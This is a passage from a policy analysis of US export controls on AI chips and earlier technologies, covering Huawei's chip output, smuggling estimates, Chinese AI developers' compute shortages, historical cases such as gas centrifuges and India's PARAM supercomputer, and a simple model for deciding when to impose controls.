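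Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory. Epoch assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth. Memory is often the bottleneck when companies run models, so Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's more easily for running models than for training them. In practice the gap is probably wider than the specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software is much more mature.

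Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2026 output amounts to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, and no more than 6 percent at the top of its range. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute paper, cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's output equals 1 to 2 percent of all American production.

Even that output depends heavily on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, used processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Epoch estimates where Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips:

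| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About two-thirds of the chips with high-bandwidth memory therefore rely on foreign suppliers. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the American restriction of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects them to use these up in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's, but Epoch considers that much smuggling implausible.

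Chipmaking tools are the other limit. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can. Epoch does not expect Chinese replacements for these machines until after 2030. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but distant chips in a system that large share congested connections.

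Huawei seems to be short of capacity rather than customers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its September 2026 conference the company brought its next training chip forward by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The Institute for Progress uses this shortage as its main reply to the claim that the controls help Huawei. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's absence does little for its sales today.

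Protection could still help Huawei later. Its revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, and it can spend that money on design and software. Futurum expects China to make memory close to the leading standard by 2028, which is more optimistic than Epoch's forecast. In Epoch's most optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

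The critics' strongest argument may be about software. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI developers kept finding faults in it. If the controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's software instead. Epoch thinks this process has only begun. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

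### Who stopped buying from Nvidia

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, an 86 percent increase. Nvidia had 34 percent of the market and Huawei had 28 percent. These figures are from the market research firm IDC, as reported in *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) on AdValorem, an investor's blog. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia was still ahead in IDC's count for the first half of the year, but Huawei may have passed it since. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

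AdValorem attributes the shift to the American ban on Nvidia's newest chips, the B200 and B300. But that ban already applied a year earlier, when Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips to China, and Washington had since loosened its rules to allow sales of the H200. Part of the fall probably reflects an unusually high starting point, since Chinese companies had reason to buy H20s quickly before they were banned in April 2025.

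Beijing's own policy explains much of the rest. After the United States lifted its H20 ban in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. In September its internet regulator barred ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, according to Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*. Chinese regulators also announced an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington allowed.

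This weakens the claim that American rules gave Huawei its market, because the Chinese government was protecting that market while Nvidia was free to sell there. But the rules may have prompted that protection, since Chinese officials had seen Washington block one chip after another and could expect it to block more. Relaxing a control may not bring back the customers who left because of it.

The loss of Chinese sales does not seem to have hurt Nvidia's research. Such harm is the other way a control could backfire. Nvidia is so short of memory that it is reducing the specifications of its next flagship chip, and it can sell any chip it doesn't ship to China to another buyer.

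### China's share of the world's computing power

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips.

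The falling share is what one would expect if the controls worked, but American companies have also had far more money. King's College London puts private AI investment in the United States at about 12 times China's. The Chinese figures are also uncertain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch did examine, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

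Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of world computing power and about a third of all the computing power in China. Counting it would raise the Chinese companies' share of the world total from 5 to roughly 8 percent.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. It also estimated the size of the Chinese black market by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, but they share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.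 The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts between 10 and 80 percent.

Other estimates are of similar magnitude. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same period. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, based partly on 132 listings for controlled chips that it found on Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) uses customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 and its supporting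 equipment use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be about a million H100s, in the upper half of Epoch's range.

Prices help explain the smuggling. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In the smuggling cases for which Epoch lists prices, buyers paid about $50,000 for an H100, compared with $25,000 to $37,500 elsewhere. A developer who mainly wanted computing power for training could therefore get it for less from a smuggler than from Nvidia. The controls still raised the cost, since even smuggled H100s cost much more than those sold elsewhere.

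### The argument that software beats the controls

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that limits on hardware are futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20 chips, which it could buy legally, and the model matched or beat other leading open models on several tests.

The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, also looked for signs of the hardware in Tencent's published code. They worked by elimination:

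- The code used a communications library that runs only on Nvidia chips.
- It used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the generation of the A100.
- It let chips in different servers read each other's memory directly, which Nvidia allows only on its data-centre chips.

That left a modern Nvidia data-centre chip, but the code could not show which one. The evidence that it was an H20 is Tencent's own statement. For controlled chips, the researchers relied on Tencent's acknowledgement that it had used A100s for an image model, and on a related team's paper that mentions eight H100s. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until 2022, and eight chips do not amount to large-scale evasion.

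Gupta and colleagues make a stronger case that methods improve. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each word, shorter numbers that take less memory, and free software that divides a model among many chips. They also point out that in June 2024 an American start-up released software that let Nvidia's gaming cards exchange data directly, which Nvidia's own software had prevented.

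But they put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). They also compared Hunyuan-Large with open models rather than the best American ones, which are private. American developers can use the same methods too. Google introduced the number format, and Microsoft wrote the software that divides the model. Epoch AI similarly argues that methods that need less memory would help Nvidia's customers as well as Huawei's.

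How much this reply matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to keep a lead over China, efficiency gains that help everyone leave that lead roughly intact. If the aim is to keep China from reaching a particular dangerous capability, each efficiency gain reduces the number of chips needed to reach it, so the controls delay China for less time.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

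Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. *US vs China* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks.

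Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company said (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Users also noticed that the model ran more slowly than its American rivals. Later that month Moonshot was reported to be seeking more of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, for a much larger successor, K4 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). The shortage did not stop Moonshot from training a leading model, but it limited how many people could use it.

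Chinese developers partly made up for their lack of chips by renting computing power abroad and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Both became harder in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against distillation and the November rule on remote access limited renting.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The article also reports that its competitor Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The new rule could delay the model to the first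 quarter of 2027 or later.

These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's describes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule lets companies apply for licences. American companies, rather than the government, also caused part of the Z.AI delay. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

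DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei's chips delayed its next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and the company still generated most of its models' output on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### China's own controls

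China can restrict exports too. In July 2023, nine months after the first American chip rule, it announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In April 2025 it did the same for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, mainly in response to American tariffs. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy.

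China's restriction on magnet exports worked, since Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China partly to restart magnet shipments. This is probably the clearest way the chip controls have undermined their own purpose. China would suffer more in a wider conflict, since Epoch estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. But a government that controls one item the other side needs immediately can win a concession even if it is more vulnerable overall.

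Beijing also restricts exports of its own technology. In 2020 it restricted exports of content-recommendation algorithms while Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok. In 2023 it banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets. In October 2026 it added 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power to the list of items that exporters must register before shipping, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. Registration is milder than a ban, but it lets officials see who is buying what, and they can tighten the rule later. American companies that use Chinese technology in these fields now face uncertainty like that which American controls created for Chinese companies.

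### Delay and what it was for

The controls have most likely delayed China by several years in making chips and by months in making AI models. Restrictions that predate the October 2022 rule caused part of the chipmaking delay. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend chips but stopped supplying the company in 2020 under an American rule, and the Netherlands was already withholding the most advanced lithography machines. Limits on tools and suppliers probably held back Chinese chipmaking more than limits on Nvidia's sales did.

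Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones, but so far most successfully for running AI models and least for training the largest ones. The controls have not yet backfired. For that to happen, Huawei would have to close the gap with Nvidia, or at least sell enough chips abroad to take customers from it, and a shortage of memory prevents both for now. That could change around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as fast as planned, and by then Chinese developers will have been using Huawei's software for years.

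American companies used the delay to build data centres and train larger models, though they had commercial reasons to do this anyway. A government plan for the delay is harder to find. Washington was slow to restrict rented computing power, and it eased some chip restrictions in exchange for magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue. The stated aim in 2022 was to slow China's military modernisation, but the public figures on chips, models and smuggling do not measure what the Chinese military has had to do without.

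Moonshot's K4 should give the best measure so far of the delay in models. If Epoch is right about the stockpile, Huawei will have run out of stored foreign memory by then, and Moonshot will have to license, smuggle or do without much of the computing power it used to rent.

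## When does a control push its target to build its own?

Chinese companies have had only a few years to respond to the controls on AI chips. Older controls have had decades to take effect, and in several cases the target ended up with its own version of the restricted product. It is harder to show that the control was the reason.

### How a control can help local makers

Suppose a company would have to spend $50 million to develop a machine that foreign firms already sell for $1.5 million. Each machine the company made would cost it $1 million to build. Customers would expect it to be slower and less reliable than the import, so they would pay only $1.2 million. The company would have to sell 250 machines to recover its development costs. If a control stops the imports, customers who need the machine might pay $3 million. At that price, the company would have to sell only 25.

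Governments often lower the number further by paying part of the development cost, which is easier to justify once a foreign country has shown it can cut off supplies. The exporter also loses sales that would have helped pay for its next model.

Several things can weaken this effect. If the home market needs only ten machines, selling them at $3 million each will not repay the developer. The need for know-how that engineers acquire only through long practice can multiply the development cost. A local maker also needs parts and tools, and if only a few firms make them, the controlling states can restrict those too, as they did with memory for Huawei's chips. Customers may not need a local maker if foreign firms outside the control sell something comparable, as they did with encryption.

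### Gas centrifuges

The gas centrifuge is the older case closest to the quantum rules, because Western governments restricted it before they knew whether it would work on an industrial scale. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235, which reactors and bombs need. Each machine separates the atoms only slightly, so engineers connect many machines in a cascade.

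The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down. In February 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported no evidence that anyone had successfully run even two connected machines, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). It still thought a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build, and estimated that a country like West Germany would need about five years to produce bomb material, one like Brazil six and a half, and one like Egypt eight, with outside help. In 1964 it raised the first estimate to eight years for a country with no knowledge of American work.

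Union Carbide's own engineers had needed far less time. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the components and ran a cascade. They worked from a design by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers had already solved the problems that stopped the Americans. Much of the uncertainty about centrifuges was therefore Western ignorance of Soviet progress.

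In July 1960 American officials asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to keep new centrifuge research secret. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes the negotiations from declassified files. German officials worried that secrecy would make commercial research look like a forbidden weapons programme, but by early 1961 all three governments had agreed. The American classification guide included new machines whose rims could move at 400 metres a second or more. The most advanced German centrifuge then reached about 300, so the guide covered machines that the Germans had not yet built. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that keeping the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

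*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states can now make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, studied 21 centrifuge programmes. He found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a slightly different figure from the same research in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reporting that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help.

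These counts show that many countries could manage without imports, but not that secrecy drove them to do so. The Germans and Dutch began their research for commercial reasons, hoping to end their dependence on American reactor fuel. Machine tools also improved everywhere, and Kemp thinks this progress removed the technical barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. McCone had understood that dependence was a motive. He suggested discouraging new producers by saturating the market with cheap American fuel, which would have kept down the price a newcomer could charge.

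The agreement probably caused some delay. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan then bought equipment through secret networks. Khan would have had less reason to steal the designs if published research had been enough to build centrifuges. He later supplied Iran and North Korea.

Iraq's experience also suggests that the unpublished know-how was valuable. Iraq started a programme in 1987 with an old American design from unclassified research, and by early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running test machines, according to ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. It then got help from a German company. Kemp offers another explanation in MIT News' *3 Questions*, saying that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and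 that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

### India's supercomputers

India's supercomputer programme is the clearest case of a control prompting a country to build its own technology, because the people involved said so. The government decided to develop a supercomputer in 1987. Patnaik writes in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* that the main motives were delays in buying an American Cray X-MP for weather forecasting and a belief that Indian engineers could do the work themselves. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with about $12 million for three years.

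American officials feared that India would use a Cray supercomputer to design nuclear weapons and missiles. They eventually allowed India's weather service to buy one under strict conditions. A second Cray, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, never left the factory in Wisconsin. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992, after officials in Washington had argued about safeguards for two years, according to a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

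By then C-DAC had its own machine, PARAM, which it completed in August 1991. It linked 256 small processors, each capable of at most 4.25 million operations a second, for a theoretical peak of about 1.1 billion. Real programs ran at 100 to 200 million, or 9 to 18 percent of the peak. Patnaik notes that C-DAC developed everything itself except the chips, which it imported. The first chips came from the British company Inmos, and the next model used the i860 from Intel, an American company, even though India had struggled to buy an American supercomputer.

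A PARAM cost about $350,000, and C-DAC had sold 30 of them by the mid-1990s, including a few abroad. At that price, 30 machines would have brought in about $10.5 million, less than the project's original budget even before subtracting the cost of building them. A private company would probably not have started the project for a market this small.

Many Indian scientists still wanted a Cray. After the United States relaxed its rules, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computer, planned to buy a Cray for high-speed work, Martin and Raghuram reported in *Fray over Cray*. An engineer who had helped adapt a weather program for PARAM, and had since joined Cray's parent company, said that PARAM's results were not exact and its performance was unstable. C-DAC's director replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway.

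Cray's trade director said the US government had essentially created a competitor, while Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine and ended up with one less powerful than the best Crays. But India had to accept limits on how it used an imported machine. In 1992 *The Times of India* reported that engineers working on a combat aircraft and missiles had been turned away from the weather service's Cray. No such limits applied to PARAM, which India could use for nuclear research or sell to anyone.

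India might well have built parallel computers in the 1990s without American controls, because cheap processors were prompting engineers in many countries to do so. The delays caused by the controls more plausibly explain why India started in 1988 and gave the work to a dedicated institute.

### The Sunway TaihuLight

The Chinese case looks similar at first. In February 2015 the United States restricted exports to the National University of Defense Technology and to supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin (Federal Register, 2015). The Guangzhou centre had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, and had planned to upgrade it with new Intel Xeon Phi processors. In June 2016 China announced a faster machine, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, which used only Chinese processors. It reached 93 petaflops (93 million billion operations a second) on the standard test, according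 to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine*.

Engineers cannot design, manufacture and install a new processor in 16 months, and the Chinese designers had been working on this line for about a decade. According to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016), the first ShenWei processor dates from 2006 at the latest, and TaihuLight's was the fourth generation. The third generation, in use about five years earlier, performed about 140 billion operations a second, while the fourth performed just over 3,000 billion, about as many as Intel's new Xeon Phi. The Wuxi centre was not among the four centres that the United States had restricted.

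The Tianhe-2 upgrade is better evidence of substitution, since its designers turned to a Chinese accelerator when they could not get Intel's chips. But the university that designed Tianhe-2 already had years of experience building processors and networks. The ban probably changed the order in which China replaced foreign parts more than it changed the goal of replacing them.

In April 2021 the United States added the Wuxi centre, Sunway Microelectronics and five other Chinese organisations to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2021). By then Chinese engineers had reportedly run a successor to TaihuLight that could perform at least a billion billion operations a second (exascale). They used a 14-nanometre manufacturing process that was already several years old, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. Like Huawei in its AI systems,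 they made up for weaker silicon by using more of it.

### Soviet computers

A protected market and state money were not enough to make the Soviet Union a leading computer maker. For 45 years CoCom, a committee of Western allies, limited the computers that communist countries could buy. Soviet industry had a huge home market and government funding for development, but it never produced a computer company that could compete abroad. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

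Galeev and Sastry judge in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom worked for practical purposes, although it leaked constantly. Smugglers diverted VAX computers that helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied advanced controls for machine tools, which helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. But leaks like these delivered individual machines and did not enable Soviet factories to make modern computers in quantity.

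CoCom's 17 members included nearly all the countries that made advanced computers, an advantage that later controls have lacked. CoCom also restricted parts and manufacturing equipment, so Soviet engineers could not openly buy the latest Western chips as C-DAC did. Few foreign engineers moved to the Soviet Union to pass on what they knew, though two Americans, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, defected and did so.

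Soviet planning may have held back the country's computing as much as the embargo did. Galeev and Sastry describe archival records of a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. The Soviet Union used its smuggled computers so badly that it might have fallen behind even if it had been free to import them.

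No one can separate the two causes completely, which limits what we can learn about China from the case. Chinese electronics companies sell worldwide, and Chinese chipmakers have hired specialists from TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

### What exporters lose

Communications satellites were already a proven product when the United States tightened its controls on them, but the case is useful because it has good market data. Licensing moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department in stages, in 1992 and 1996. Congress returned it to the State Department in the defence act for fiscal year 1999 because of concerns about technology transfer, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. American companies had been launching satellites on Chinese rockets and had advised Chinese engineers after failed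 launches, which might have helped China improve its missiles.

After the United States again classified satellites as munitions, the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 to 41 percent, but some of that decline would have happened anyway. In 1997 and 1998, American companies launched dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks, which raised their share in the baseline years. Orders collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended.

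European companies did respond directly to the rules, however. Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites that it advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the American munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005 onward. The rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but China still had access to Western satellites and launch customers. As with encryption, the new competitors were in allied countries.

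In 2013 Congress allowed the President to take commercial satellites off the munitions list, and most came off it in November 2014. Exports to China stayed prohibited. The munitions rules had also applied to sales to allies for 15 years, although the concern had been about China.

Officials had seen the danger to research early. In 1999 William Reinsch, a senior Commerce official, warned that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry," according to Issues in Science and Technology. He assumed that commercial sales pay for much of the engineering that the military also uses.

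*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines more recent controls through American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to American restrictions. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones in the United States or in friendly countries. They also became less likely to start selling to other Chinese companies, for fear that these would pass the goods on. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in stock market value, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*. The total loss was $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers. Bank lending to these suppliers also fell, as did their profitability and employment.

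Stock prices reflect what investors expect, so the $130 billion doesn't measure lost research. In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a defender of the controls accepts that they reduce companies' sales but argues that only the companies' position relative to foreign rivals matters. By that standard, a control does more damage when rivals can fill the orders, as European satellite makers could.

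### Chinese companies after 2007

Case studies cannot show what a target would have done without a control, but *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually good comparison. In 2006 the United States drafted a rule requiring licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft covered 77 categories of goods. After public comments and a review, officials removed 18, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the remaining 59.

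The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with companies that had imported only the goods that officials removed. They followed both groups until 2013. The table gives the changes among the first group relative to the second:

| Outcome | Change after 2007 |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
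| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Companies replaced some, but not most, of the American goods with imports from other countries. They also did much more research, both on substitutes and in other fields, where patent applications rose by 41.6 percent.

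The largest increase was among the Chinese companies that supplied the controlled goods. Their related patent applications rose by 361 percent, but from a very low level. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year, so 100 suppliers went from about two applications a year to about nine. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014. Those records would include a company that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it, but might miss one that tried and failed, so the estimated effect could be too large.

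The comparison between importers is stronger but imperfect. Officials removed goods partly because they were less important to the military or easier to buy elsewhere, so the two groups already faced different conditions. China also began a national drive for "indigenous innovation" in 2006, and its subsidies may have favoured the same strategic goods that worried US officials. When the researchers matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which required complete records for every company, gave similar but less certain estimates.

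More patents do not necessarily mean better technology. Chinese local governments subsidised patent applications in these years, which gave companies a reason to file for minor inventions. To check whether companies were just copying foreign technology, Liu and colleagues counted only the applications that the patent office later granted. These rose too, which is evidence against copying, but an original invention can still be unimportant. The fall in sales suggests that the new research had not fully made up for the lost imports by 2013. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites another study, of dual-use controls from 2007 to 2019, which found that Chinese manufacturers produced "more high-quality innovations".

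Controls by other countries have had similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas led to new sources of supply and more innovation around the world in industries that use the metals. They also cite Réka Juhász's study of the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade kept British goods out of France. French manufacturers adopted mechanised cotton spinning, and the effects on French industry lasted after the blockade ended. But the French already knew the machines were worth copying, because they worked and made money in British mills.

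## Is it better to act early or to wait?

Export officials who face the Collingridge dilemma can use a simple calculation to see what the choice between acting early and waiting depends on.

### A break-even chance

Suppose officials can impose a control now, or wait a few years until they know whether the technology works. Acting now is worthwhile if:

p × D × (e − w) > extra cost

Here *p* is the chance that the technology works, and *D* is the harm it would do if it worked and nobody controlled it. Acting now would prevent a share *e* of that harm, and acting later a share *w*. The extra cost is how much more early control costs than later control, including lost sales, paperwork and slower research. Companies and laboratories bear much of it even if the technology never works.

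In an invented example, a technology would cause 30 units of harm if it worked (*D* = 30). Early control would prevent half of that harm (*e* = 0.5), late control would prevent a fifth (*w* = 0.2), and acting early has an extra cost of 1 unit. If the technology works, acting early prevents 30 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 9 more units of harm than acting late. Early control is worthwhile if 9 × *p* is more than 1, where *p* is the probability that the technology works, so *p* has to be above about 11 percent. So officials could reasonably restrict a technology that they expected to fail.

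Suppose the target responds to the early control by building its own version, which cuts *e* to 0.3. Acting early then prevents only 3 more units of harm than acting late, and the break-even chance rises to about 33 percent. If substitution cut *e* below 0.2, the early control would do worse than the late one even if the technology were certain to work.

The gap between *e* and *w* matters as much as *p*, since the formula multiplies the two. Much of the public argument over quantum computers is about *p*, whether they will ever be useful, but officials can find out more about the gap in advance by counting the foreign suppliers and estimating how long the target would need to replace them.

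*p* is fixed in the formula, but a control can change it. With the original numbers and a 20 percent chance, the expected harm is 4.8 if officials act late and 3 if they act early, so acting early gains 0.8 after subtracting the extra cost. If the target's government responds by spending enough to raise the chance to 25 percent, the expected harm after acting early is 3.75, and the gain shrinks to 0.05. Chinese companies did increase their research after the American restrictions of 2007, although those goods already worked. A control could also lower *p* by cutting the target's engineers off from foreign colleagues they depend on.

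A control can also harm the state that imposes it beyond lost sales. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which the US Department of Commerce set up in 2006, concluded that high walls around large parts of American science would probably hurt both national defense and commerce (Evans 2019, *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*).

Finally, competitors can learn from a control list what a government fears. Evans argues that publishing the key parameters of a very new technology is close to exporting it. In 2004 Wassenaar members debated how to list quantum cryptography, a way of sending secret keys that lets users detect an eavesdropper. Worries about giving away information influenced the wording at least as much as the physics did, and the entry has no technical parameters. Omitting them protects sensitive information, but exporters have to guess what the entry covers.

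### Option value

The formula assumes that officials can still do something useful later. Some decisions make that impossible, and in 1974 economists showed how to account for this.

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could not know how much people would value the forests in future. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) reached a similar result. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

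The argument for keeping options open can also favour acting early. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applies it to cases where waiting does the permanent damage. If an authority stops pollution and then learns that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the lake's fish die out, it may not be able to bring them back. Allowing a sale or a publication can be similarly irreversible. Officials who refuse a licence this year can grant it next year, but they can't take a design back from a foreign laboratory that has read it.

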